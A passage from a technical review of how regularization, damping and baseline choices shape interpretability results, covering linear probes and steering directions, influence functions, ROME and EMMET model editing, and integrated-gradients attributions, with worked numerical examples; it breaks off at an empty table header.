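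These experiments cover one language model and numerical targets. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, studied two binary properties, truthfulness and sentiment, in newer Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They added a constant to the diagonal of the within-class covariance matrix, inverted the matrix, and multiplied the difference between the class means by the result. The larger the constant, the closer the resulting direction is to the plain difference of means. To compare the directions fairly, they adjusted the strength of each intervention so that all had the same effect on the model's predictions for unrelated text.

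Detection worked best when the regularization constant was roughly equal to the average variance of an activation entry, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference of means. Steering worked best when the constant was 10 to 316 times the average variance. For truthfulness, the best constant for detection gave only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and property, steering needed at least as much regularization as detection.

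The exact optimum for steering is less certain. For sentiment, intermediate directions initially steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means. With the same texts for probing and steering, this advantage disappeared in two of the three models. In Gemma, an intermediate direction gained a large advantage for truthfulness instead.

Choosing the penalty by validation accuracy, as *RAPTOR* (2026) does for logistic probes, is reasonable if the probe is only used for detection. If the researcher wants to claim that the network uses the direction, Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by its effect in interventions. The evidence for the claim should come from a separate set of interventions, because the first set was used to choose the penalty.

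Penalties are also hard to compare between models. Sadeghi and Becker found an average variance of about 0.01 per entry in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma. A penalty of 1 would be a hundred times the average variance in Llama but have almost no effect in Gemma.

### Logistic probes when the classes separate perfectly

Most probes for two-class properties use logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the activation's entries into a probability. Its loss on one example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m is the weighted sum, with its sign set so that m is positive when the probe classifies the example correctly. If the probe classifies every training example correctly, doubling the weights doubles every margin and lowers the loss. The loss is 0.31 at a margin of 1, 0.13 at a margin of 2 and 0.00005 at a margin of 10. Without a penalty on the weights, no finite set of weights minimizes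 the loss, so they keep growing until the software stops.

Perfect separation is common because activations have many entries. In a space of 99 or more dimensions, a flat boundary can almost always separate 100 examples into two classes, even if the labels are random. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 visual concepts, such as dogs and cars, on activations from an image classifier. With 50 positive and 50 negative images per concept, all 148 were perfectly separable, but on new images the probes were right only 81% of the time on average.

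The length of the weight vector means nothing in this case, so researchers report only its direction, which depends on the algorithm. Under ordinary gradient descent, the direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the two classes. A squared penalty on the weights gives the same direction as its strength shrinks towards zero. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues reported that Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, gave noticeably different weights. Two researchers with the same data and loss function can therefore report different directions because they used different software settings.

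A fixed penalty guarantees a single best direction for the probe, but that direction depends on the penalty. A very strong penalty keeps the weights close to zero, where the loss falls fastest along the difference between the class means, so the probe points almost exactly in that direction. This dependence is not ill-conditioning, because no error is magnified. It is not quite non-identifiability either, because a larger dataset may no longer be separable and would then have a single best answer even without a penalty.

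The methods sometimes agree anyway. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared logistic probes with differences of means in a Llama and a Qwen model. For compassion, the average cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.99 in Llama and 0.98 in Qwen. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more.

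### Why probe weights do not show where a signal is

The difference of means requires no matrix inverse and no optimizer, which helps explain why it varied so little in the refitting test in the first section. It also means something different from a probe's weights. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the difference with two brain sensors. The first records the signal of interest plus the heartbeat, and the second records only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the signal perfectly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second sensor gets as large a weight as the first, although it contains none of the signal.

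Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, and the way the signal appears in the data a pattern. For a single probe, multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix turns the filter into the pattern. In another of their examples, two classes differ only in the first sensor's average. Within each class the sensors have variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30, which makes the best weights proportional to (1, 2). Multiplying by the covariance matrix gives

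first sensor: 1.02 × 1 − 0.30 × 2 = 0.42
second sensor: −0.30 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 = 0

The pattern correctly shows that only the first sensor carries the signal. The condition number of this matrix is only about 20, and the weights are exactly right for classification. More data or higher precision would not make them easier to interpret.

Least-squares weights are the inverse of the features' covariance matrix multiplied by the features' covariances with the target. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix cancels the inverse and leaves the covariances with the target. Ridge weights approach the same direction as the penalty becomes very strong. When the target has two classes, these covariances are proportional to the difference between the class means.

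Regularization only partly solves the problem of interpretation. Haufe and colleagues simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors and correlated each method's output with the true pattern. The correlation was 0.44 for unregularized logistic weights, 0.76 for weights fitted with a squared penalty, and 0.96 to 0.99 for patterns computed from the weights. The weights also pointed to a region that contained no signal, and a bootstrap would not have revealed this mistake because it was consistent across repeated simulations.

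A pattern describes how a property shows up in the activations, which may not match what later layers read. It also includes any incidental difference between the two classes. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that difference-of-means probes worked well with few examples but, unlike logistic probes, did not become more accurate with more data. They suggest that if 99 of 100 pictures of a concept share a background, one counterexample hardly changes the average.

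The direction also depends on the choice of prompts. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) computed differences of means for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The resulting directions were distinct, though they steered the model about equally well.

### The case for whitening

Ridge suppresses directions of low variance. Whitening amplifies them relative to the others by rescaling the data so that every direction has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, argue that ordinary penalties give high-variance directions an unfair advantage. If one direction has half the standard deviation of another, it needs twice the weight to have the same effect on the prediction, which makes its squared penalty four times as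 large. The maximum-margin direction is also biased toward high-variance directions.

This preference is harmful when the high-variance directions carry a spurious cue, one that usually accompanies the property but is not part of it. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues showed how much probes can rely on such cues. For each concept, they trained a second probe whose positive examples were only images that the first probe had wrongly accepted, so none of them contained the concept. The second probe still detected the concept with 74% accuracy, and its direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.62 with the first probe's.

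Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Whitening the activations before training the probe raised the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. Rescaling each entry separately to a variance of 1, a common default, lowered it by about 10 points. Whitening also helped on pictures of faces, where hair colour was correlated with gender. It made no significant difference on a language task in which negation words were the misleading cue, perhaps because this cue does not dominate the variance or because the task depends on negation.

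These results are compatible with those of Emneby and colleagues because the two studies deal with different errors. Low-variance directions are risky when their covariance with the target is noise or when the network does not use what they contain, while the risk with high-variance directions is that they may contain a cue that will not hold in new situations. Holstege and colleagues also judged their probes only by accuracy and did not test whether the networks used the directions.

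For regression probes, the two remedies cannot simply be combined, because ridge does not change the direction of a probe trained on whitened activations. Whitening makes the variance 1 in every direction, so ridge divides every weight by the same number, 1 + λ/n, however strong the penalty. In the Llama experiment, whitening the activations and then applying ridge would have produced the direction that had no effect.

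Whitening also magnifies noise if some variances are close to zero. In a simulation by Holstege and colleagues, whitening performed poorly when there were about as many noise variables as examples. For their main results, they used a shrinkage estimator, which corrects the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix before whitening.

Which method fits depends on what the probe is for:

| Purpose of the probe | Suitable method | Test |
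|---|---|---|
| Detecting a property in data like the training data | Ridge or logistic regression, with the penalty chosen by accuracy | Accuracy on new examples |
| Detecting it when a dominant, misleading cue may change | Whitening with a shrinkage estimator | Accuracy where the cue and the property disagree |
| Describing how the property appears in the activations | Difference of means, or the weights multiplied by the covariance matrix | Resampled data and different prompts |
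| Finding a direction the network uses | Ridge over a wide range of penalties, with the difference of means as a comparison | Interventions not used to choose the penalty |

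## What happens when a method inverts a nearly singular matrix?

A matrix with an eigenvalue of zero is singular, so it has no inverse. If an eigenvalue is only close to zero, the inverse exists but greatly enlarges any component along the corresponding eigenvector. Influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change without a given training example, invert a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. This matrix is nearly singular, and the usual remedy, damping, can change which training examples rank as most influential. Model editing, which replaces a fact that a language model has learned, often relies on the inverse covariance matrix of a layer's activations. Some of its most severe failures came largely from a fault in the code, although they looked like the result of ill-conditioning.

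### The influence function

The direct way to measure a training example's influence is to retrain the model without it. Doing this for every example takes too much computation, so in 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang proposed estimating the effect with a technique from robust statistics.

Suppose that training on n examples has reached a minimum of the average loss. The gradients of the individual examples then cancel out. Removing one example, z, upsets this balance by its gradient divided by n, and the parameters move until the gradients cancel again. Along a direction in which the loss has curvature h, a move of length x changes the slope by hx. The required move is therefore the gradient of z along that direction divided by nh. With many parameters, the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, takes the place of h. Multiplying the move by the gradient of the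 loss on a test example gives the estimated change in that loss. Researchers usually leave out the factor 1/n, which does not affect the ranking:

score = ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A positive score means that removing z would raise the test loss, so z helped the model. The score is a sum with one term for each eigenvector of H. Each term is the product of the test and training examples' gradient components along that eigenvector, divided by the eigenvalue.

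### Why a deep network's Hessian is nearly singular

The formula works well for models such as logistic regression with a penalty on the weights, whose loss curves upwards in every direction. But Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* that most eigenvalues of a deep network's Hessian cluster near zero. One reason is that a network often has more parameters than training examples, so many combinations of weights fit the data equally well. Another is a symmetry in the many networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the predictions, so the loss is flat along that path.

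Some eigenvalues are negative because training often stops at a point that is not a minimum, where the loss still curves downwards in some directions. Dividing by a negative eigenvalue reverses the sign of that direction's contribution, so a helpful example can appear harmful. Damping adds a constant to every eigenvalue, as ridge does in a probe, but a small constant may not be enough to make them all positive. In an image classifier that Schioppa and colleagues examined, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the damping was about 0.0001. Damping of this size can make the problem worse by moving a negative eigenvalue closer to zero, for example from −0.00011 to −0.00001.

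Many methods therefore replace the Hessian with a matrix that cannot have negative eigenvalues. A common choice is the empirical Fisher matrix, which multiplies each training example's gradient by its own transpose and averages the results. This matrix can still have many zero eigenvalues. If it is built from 5,000 gradients, at most 5,000 of its eigenvalues are non-zero, so in a network with a million parameters at least 995,000 are exactly zero. Damping is still necessary, but it no longer has to offset negative eigenvalues.

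### How damping can reverse a ranking

Suppose a matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 0.000001. Training example A affects the test example only through the direction with eigenvalue 1, where the product of their gradient components is 500. Training example B affects it only through the direction with eigenvalue 0.000001, where the product is 1.

| Damping | Score of A | Score of B | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
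| 0 | 500 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.0001 | 500 | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| 0.002 | 499 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.01 | 495 | 100 | 101 |

With damping of 0.0001, B appears about 20 times as influential as A. With damping of 0.01, A appears about five times as influential as B. The ranking reverses at about 0.002, although the model, the data and the gradients stay the same. As the damping grows further, the scores become proportional to the plain products, 500 and 1. TracIn, which adds up products of gradients from several stages of training, uses no inverse and so resembles this limit.

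Damping makes the scores less sensitive to errors in the matrix. Suppose the second eigenvalue is really 0.000002. Without damping, this tiny correction halves B's score. Damping of 0.0001 reduces the drop to 1%, and damping of 0.01 reduces it to 0.01%.

Damping also limits how far the estimate has to extrapolate. If there are 10,000 training examples and B's own gradient along the second direction is 1, the undamped formula predicts that removing B moves the parameters by 100. Individual weights are usually smaller than 1, and the formula assumes constant curvature over the whole move, which is unlikely at such a distance. Damping of 0.01 reduces the predicted move to 0.01.

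Another option is to discard the directions whose eigenvalues are small in absolute value, as Schioppa and colleagues describe. Keeping one eigenvalue in the example gives A a score of 500 and B a score of 0, so the choice of cut-off matters as much as the choice of damping would.

### What a damped score estimates

Early tests of influence functions treated retraining as the correct answer. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, trained a tiny network on the 150-flower Iris dataset so they could compute the Hessian exactly. When they trained the network with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, the influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining. Without weight decay, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation was 0.51 even after they added damping of 0.001. The estimates also got worse as networks grew deeper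 or wider.

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size and found no significant effect of depth or width. They suspected the retraining procedure, because a larger network jumped away from its original minimum when retrained, and influence functions assume that it stays nearby. Their estimates still became much worse on larger networks and datasets, so the two studies disagree mainly about the cause.

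Damping itself accounts for part of the mismatch. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain that it has the same effect as penalizing the squared distance between the new parameters and the original ones. Along a direction with curvature h, removing an example with gradient g then means minimizing

½hx² − (g/n)x + ½λx²

where λ is the damping. The minimum is at x = g/(n(h + λ)), which is the damped formula. The score therefore estimates what would happen if the model started from its trained weights, adjusted to the loss of one example and paid a price for moving. That is a different question from how the model would have turned out if it had never seen the example.

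Bae and colleagues also allowed for the fact that training often stops early. Retraining then changes the model partly because it trains for longer, whatever the researcher removes. They defined a modified target that keeps the predictions on the training data close to those of the original model and penalizes movement of the weights. On the MNIST dataset of handwritten digits, they removed 20 randomly chosen examples one at a time and correlated the influence estimates with three versions of the true answer:

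| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | Modified target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network with two hidden layers | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty examples give only rough correlations, and the rank correlation for LeNet was just 0.52 even on the modified target, but the overall difference is still large. Influence functions can be accurate about the modified target while being nearly useless for predicting the result of retraining from scratch. Bae and colleagues argue that the modified target is good enough for finding mislabelled or unusually influential examples. It gives an auditor much weaker evidence about whether a model would still have a dangerous ability if its developer had left out a certain document.

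More damping makes the equations easier to solve and keeps the estimate within the range where its approximations hold. But it also makes the quantity being estimated differ more from the result of retraining, so no single damping value is best for both purposes.

Stronger damping can be interpreted as a shorter training run. When gradient descent runs on a loss with constant curvature, the effect of removing a training example takes very long to build up fully in directions with tiny eigenvalues. With a learning rate of 0.1, B's score in the example would reach about 100 after 1,000 steps and 9,950 after 100,000 steps, while A's would be 500 in both cases. These are almost the scores for damping of 0.01 and 0.0001, respectively. In a real network the curvature changes during training, and Schioppa and colleagues found that influence functions' predictions became less accurate as retraining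 went on. They conclude that influence functions predict the effect of a limited number of additional training steps.

Some of the disagreement with retraining is sampling noise. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that one example in a large dataset usually changes the result less than a new seed does. If removing an example changes the test loss by 0.001 on average, and the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, a researcher must train about 800 models with the example and 800 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. A low correlation with a single retrained model may therefore be weak evidence about the quality of the estimate.

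Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions without assuming that the loss has a single minimum. Their version ignores directions whose eigenvalue is exactly zero but divides by every other eigenvalue, however small. The derivation applies only once training has run long enough for the directions with nonzero eigenvalues to settle, so an eigenvalue of 0.000001 remains a practical problem.

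### How much the damping matters on benchmarks

In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how damping and other settings affect several methods for tracing a model's output to its training data. They used three standard benchmarks: a simple network on MNIST, a ResNet-9 classifier on a two-class version of the CIFAR images, and the language model GPT-2 on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia text.

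Wang and colleagues measured quality with the linear datamodeling score. To calculate it, a researcher retrains the model on many random subsets of the training data and records each retrained model's output on a test example. The attribution method predicts each output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. Wang and colleagues used 50 retrained models for each experiment.

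In one comparison, raising the damping from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled this score. The method was a version of influence functions that uses conjugate gradients, an algorithm that approaches the solution of a linear system step by step without building the inverse. By default, Wang and colleagues stopped it after ten steps. The number of steps it needs grows with the condition number, which damping lowers, so part of the improvement may have come from a more accurate solution rather than a better choice of target. If the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the smallest is close to 0, ten steps reduce the standard worst-case error bound by 18% at damping of 0.0001 and by 86% at 0.01.

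The effect of damping also depends on the size of the compressed gradients. TRAK and LoGra, two widely used methods, save memory by projecting each gradient onto a smaller number of random directions. Using more directions keeps more information, but earlier work had found that it made TRAK worse. Wang and colleagues traced this to insufficient damping; TRAK's default in their study was zero. With 8,192 directions, TRAK performed poorly at low damping but did better than with fewer directions once the damping was high enough. This makes sense if the number of directions approaches or exceeds the number of training examples. With 5,000 examples, a matrix of 512 rows can have an ordinary inverse, but one of 8,192 rows must be singular.

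The best settings differed between benchmarks. Using the model after 5 passes through the training data gave the best result for the simple network on MNIST but a poor one for ResNet-9. Wang and colleagues also found that further training could make the attributions worse, but they could not explain why.

### Choosing the damping without retraining

Tuning a probe's penalty takes a few seconds per value, but calculating the linear datamodeling score may require hundreds of retrained models. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a quantity that they could compute from the original model alone. Let fᵢ be the eigenvalues of the empirical Fisher matrix, gᵢ the test example's gradient along each eigenvector and λ the damping. For k = 1, 2 and 3, they compute

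tₖ = Σ gᵢ² fᵢ / (fᵢ + λ)ᵏ

and combine the results into the indicator t₂/√(t₁t₃), which always lies between 0 and 1. With very strong damping, the denominators are nearly the same in every direction and the indicator is close to 1. It is low when the inverse still treats the directions very unequally. The procedure tries several values of the damping, averages the indicator over a set of test examples, and picks the value that brings the average closest to 0.5.

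Suppose the test example in the earlier illustration has a gradient of 1 along both directions. The indicator is then 0.10 with damping of 0.0001 and 0.71 with damping of 0.01. The procedure would choose damping of 0.01 over 0.0001, and so rank A first.

The target of 0.5 is partly a rule of thumb. Wang and colleagues proved that increasing the damping improves the expected score as long as the indicator is below a second quantity, which depends on retrained models. They replaced that quantity with 0.5 because this worked, and 0.4 and 0.6 worked about equally well. In six combinations of data, model and projection size, the chosen damping was clearly better than none and often close to the best value. Setting the damping to a fixed percentile of the eigenvalues did not work consistently.

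This procedure lets researchers choose the damping without relying on how plausible the top-ranked examples look. But it tunes the damping to predict how models trained on random subsets behave, and an audit may have a different purpose. Even with well-chosen damping, the top examples might change if the value were halved or doubled, which researchers can easily check without retraining.

### Cases where damping hardly matters

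Some newer methods are much less sensitive to damping. Ordinary influence functions estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores, which is misleading if the members are near-duplicates. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) add a term for each pair of examples to account for their overlap. They removed groups of 400 similar images from MNIST and from FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, and compared the predictions with retrained models. When the damping rose from 0.005 to 0.1, the rank correlation barely changed for their method and was somewhat less stable for ordinary influence functions.

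This test used small networks and did not try damping as low as 0.0001, where Wang and colleagues found much worse results. In the two-direction example, A also stays ahead of B at every damping value from 0.005 to 0.1. The new method's stability may therefore depend on starting with a reasonable amount of damping.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested influence functions on language models in a more controlled way. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained a second version of each without the sentences that contained a certain grammatical construction or fact. They kept only the test cases that the full model got right and the filtered model got wrong. The removed sentences evidently made the difference in these cases, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

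To focus on the construction, they scored each training sentence by how much more it influenced the correct version of a test sentence than the incorrect one. In the largest model, removed sentences made up to 86% of the top ten for constructions such as "there are few cars". They made up at most 51% for two other constructions, 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and 35% for facts. Many of the others were indirectly relevant. For example, a sentence about a boy who hurt his knee may help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For reflexive pronouns, however, a simple keyword search found the removed sentences every time.

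Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions of K-FAC, a method that approximates the Fisher matrix layer by layer, and found that changing the damping made little difference. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the average share by 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points, and the largest change for a single construction was 3.6 points. In one version, the damping is a multiple of the average eigenvalue, so a setting of 0.01 is not equivalent to adding 0.01 directly, as other methods do. A method without any inverse was consistently the weakest they compared, which suggests that using the inverse is worthwhile if the damping is adequate.

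The same experiments show that an average can stay stable while the rankings behind it change. One way of speeding up K-FAC produced sentence scores that had a rank correlation of only 0.20 to 0.75 with the other versions' scores, depending on the construction. Yet its share of removed sentences in the top ten was at most 6 points below the best version's. This comparison used only 16 test pairs per construction, and the main experiments used a single training seed. Such results may be good enough for a developer who wants to know what kind of data taught a model some behaviour, but they give less support to a claim that a particular document was responsible.

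### How ROME edits a fact

Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) uses a similar inverse to insert a new fact into a language model by changing a single weight matrix, W. It assumes that W works like a memory, in which an activation representing a subject (the key, k) retrieves an activation representing what the model knows about that subject (the value, Wk).

To change the president of the United States from Donald Trump to Joe Biden, ROME first computes the key for "the United States". It then searches for a value, v*, that makes the model answer "Joe Biden". Finally, it looks for a new weight matrix that turns k into exactly v* and disturbs the values of other keys as little as possible. The solution is to add the following update to W:

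Δ = (v* − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

C is the covariance matrix of the keys from a large sample of text, computed without subtracting their mean. Its inverse weights the update towards directions in which other keys usually have small components. The denominator scales the update so that Δk equals exactly v* − Wk, the change that the edit requires.

### A near-zero denominator caused by the code

Some individual ROME edits ruined the whole model. *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun et al., 2024) compared these edits with ordinary ones and found that the denominator in ROME's update formula was far too small. In GPT-2-XL, it averaged 0.04 for the harmful edits and 9.60 for the others, a factor of 240. The numerator was only about twice as large for the harmful edits.

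The cause was an inconsistency in ROME's official code. To make an edit work in different contexts, ROME puts several random pieces of text before the subject and averages the resulting keys. But one part of the denominator used this average, and the other used the key of the subject with no text before it. For most subjects the two keys are similar, so the mistake does little harm. In nearly all the harmful edits to GPT-2-XL and to another model, GPT-J, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token is processed without any earlier context, and its activations in these models are very different from those of later tokens.

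This failure can occur even when the matrix is well conditioned. Suppose C is the identity matrix, which has the lowest possible condition number, 1. Let the averaged key be (1, 0) and the key without preceding text be (0.01, 1). The denominator should be 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1, but even in exact arithmetic the faulty code computes 1 × 0.01 + 0 × 1 = 0.01, which makes the update 100 times too large.

When the formula uses the same key in both places, its denominator is always positive, and a small eigenvalue of C enlarges the numerator and denominator together. The update can then be at most about half the square root of C's condition number times as large as the smallest update that would achieve the edit. Ill-conditioning is still possible, since a condition number of 10,000 could make the update 50 times as large as that minimum. If the keys are inconsistent, the denominator can be arbitrarily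 close to zero, so the update can be arbitrarily large.

Yang and colleagues corrected the code and repeated the harmful edits. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The table gives the highest perplexity after any of the edits, along with how often the edits succeeded:

| Model | Perplexity before editing | With the original code | With consistent keys | Edits that worked after the fix | Edits that worked with text before the subject |
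|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 69 | 26,085 | 71 | 5% | 100% |
| GPT-J | 49 | 25,909 | 52 | 31% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 33 | 10,575 | 33 | 19% | 91% |

Consistent keys prevented the collapse, but most of the edits then failed to change the model's answer. The corrected code attaches the new fact to the key a subject has when it follows other text, but the test prompts began with the subject, which produced a different key. When Yang and colleagues put random text before these prompts, nearly all the edits worked. Even so, only 17% carried over to rephrased prompts in GPT-2-XL, compared with 42% of ordinary edits.

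Llama-2-7B normally avoids the first-token problem because it adds a special token at the start of every prompt. When the researchers removed that token, the model collapsed on such subjects. Even with the token, 21 of 21,919 edits were harmful, and these involved subjects that ended with a full stop. Consistent keys prevented these collapses too, but Yang and colleagues did not establish why the full stop mattered.

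Correcting the code removes most of the evidence that the edited layer stored something essential. A researcher who knew only that one small edit had destroyed the model might have drawn that conclusion.

### Ill-conditioning in batches of edits

Real ill-conditioning can arise when a method makes many edits at once. EMMET extends ROME to a batch of facts and requires every new key to produce its new value exactly. If the columns of K are the new keys and the columns of R are the required changes in value, the update is

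Δ = R(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

For a single fact, the matrix KᵀC⁻¹K is ROME's denominator. For a batch, it has one row and one column per fact, and its entries measure how similar the keys are after the inverse covariance has rescaled them. If two keys are nearly the same, as they may be for two facts about one subject, the matrix is nearly singular even if the code is correct.

Suppose two keys each have a similarity of 1 with themselves and 0.999 with each other. Their similarity matrix is the one from the first section's example of two nearly identical variables, with eigenvalues of 1.999 and 0.001. If both edits require a change of 1 in the same entry of the value, the inversion causes no difficulty. If they require changes of 1.1 and 0.9, the method has to produce different values from almost identical keys. The inverse multiplies the difference by 1,000, and the total disturbance to the values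 of other keys is 4.6 times as large as when both changes are 1.

EMMET addresses this by adding a small constant to the diagonal of this matrix. A constant of 0.1 reduces the disturbance to slightly below its original level. But both edits now produce a change of about 0.95, so the model no longer distinguishes between the two facts. Ridge similarly almost removed the difference between the two probe weights.

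The constant also changes the problem the method solves. MEMIT, another method for editing many facts at once, allows errors in the new values and minimizes a weighted sum of the squared errors on the new facts and the squared changes to the existing values. Adding a constant to EMMET's matrix gives the exact solution to this kind of problem, with the constant as the weight on the existing values. An edit may therefore fail because limiting changes to the existing values reduced accuracy on the new facts, even if the model stores the fact where the researcher expected.

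## How much does an attribution depend on its baseline and its sampling?

The choice of baseline changes what an attribution measures, just as damping changes what an influence score estimates. The baseline determines which change in the output the attribution divides among the parts of the input, so two reasonable baselines can give opposite explanations of the same prediction without either being wrong. Some methods, such as LIME and KernelSHAP, also draw random samples, which makes their scores vary from run to run even if the researcher changes nothing.

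### Integrated gradients

A simple way to score an input is to multiply its value by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. For the function f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), the output is 1 and both derivatives are 1, so each input scores 1. The scores add up to 2, twice the output, because the gradient at (1, 1) describes only very small changes around that point.

Integrated gradients, which Mukund Sundararajan, Ankur Taly and Qiqi Yan proposed in 2017, instead averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x:

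attribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂f/∂xᵢ along the line

The attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

With a baseline of (0, 0), the line runs through the points (t, t). The derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5, so x₁ gets an attribution of 0.5, and so does x₂. With a baseline of (0, 1), x₂ stays at 1, so the derivative with respect to x₁ is always 1 and x₁ gets 1. x₂ gets 0 because it doesn't change.

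| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The function is like a safe that needs two keys. If we start with no keys in the lock, each key gets half the credit for opening it. If the second key is already in the lock, the first gets all the credit. All three rows are correct answers to different questions.

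A small change in the baseline causes only a small change in the attributions, so this is not ill-conditioning. With a baseline of (0, b), the attributions are (1 + b)/2 and (1 − b)/2, so moving b from 0 to 0.01 changes each by only 0.005. The rows of the table differ because their baselines are far apart, and more data or higher precision would not make them agree. The attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. If the inputs start at (0, 0) and x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ moves, x₂ receives the entire attribution.

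Integrated gradients has a numerical error because software approximates the average gradient with a finite number of steps. With a baseline of (0, 0) and ten steps, taking the gradient at the start of each step gives 0.45 for each input. These attributions sum to 0.9, but f(x) − f(x′) is 1, so comparing the two reveals the error.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, see an advantage in choosing the baseline explicitly, since this makes clear which question is being asked. For a weather forecast, the baseline could be the average for the time of year, a reference forecast or another run of the same forecast. In some methods the choice is implicit. Multiplying the gradient by the input, for example, approximates the change in the model's output from an input of all zeros. Subtracting the mean from each variable, a routine preprocessing step,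 changes the question because zero then represents the average state.

### Baselines for images

With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. This is a problem if the object in the picture is black. If the baseline is a blurred copy of the picture, areas that are already smooth get little attribution.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of the baseline using 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, and the classifier ResNet18. Its metric, DiffID, is the score on an insertion test minus the score on a deletion test. The insertion test adds pixels to an uninformative image, starting with those that have the highest attributions, and the deletion test removes pixels from the original in the same order. If the attributions are good, the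 model's confidence rises quickly during insertion and falls quickly during deletion, so a higher DiffID is better.

| Method | Black baseline | Mean colour | Blurred copy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided integrated gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral integrated gradients | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

The guided method changes the pixels with the smallest gradients first. The spectral method, which Kim and colleagues introduced, breaks the difference between the image and the baseline into components and adds the largest ones first. These usually contain coarse shapes, and the fine detail follows.

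The score of ordinary integrated gradients nearly doubled when a blurred copy replaced the black baseline. The ranking of the methods also depended on the baseline. With a black baseline, the spectral method scored more than twice as high as integrated gradients, but with a blurred one its lead was only about 3%, and with the mean colour the guided method did best. Two different maps can have the same DiffID, so a small range of scores does not show that the attributions stayed the same. The test also has its own baseline, because something has to replace the pixels it removes.

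In *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, Myana, Jha and Wu (2026) compared twelve baselines on two image classifiers, the transformer EVA-02 and the convolutional network ResNet101. They tested their own variant of integrated gradients, ERIG. At each step along the line, ERIG divides the change in output among the pixels using weights that depend on the pixels' squared gradients.

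The table compares seven of the baselines on three measures. The insertion score is higher when confidence rises faster as the pixels appear. Overlap is the Jaccard index between the highlighted pixels and the object's annotated outline, averaged over several thresholds for highlighting. Magnification is the relative change in the attributions divided by the relative change in the image, taking the largest value from 50 small random changes. It resembles a condition number, but 50 random changes may miss the worst case.

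| Baseline | Insertion, EVA-02 | Insertion, ResNet101 | Overlap, EVA-02 | Overlap, ResNet101 | Magnification, EVA-02 | Magnification, ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
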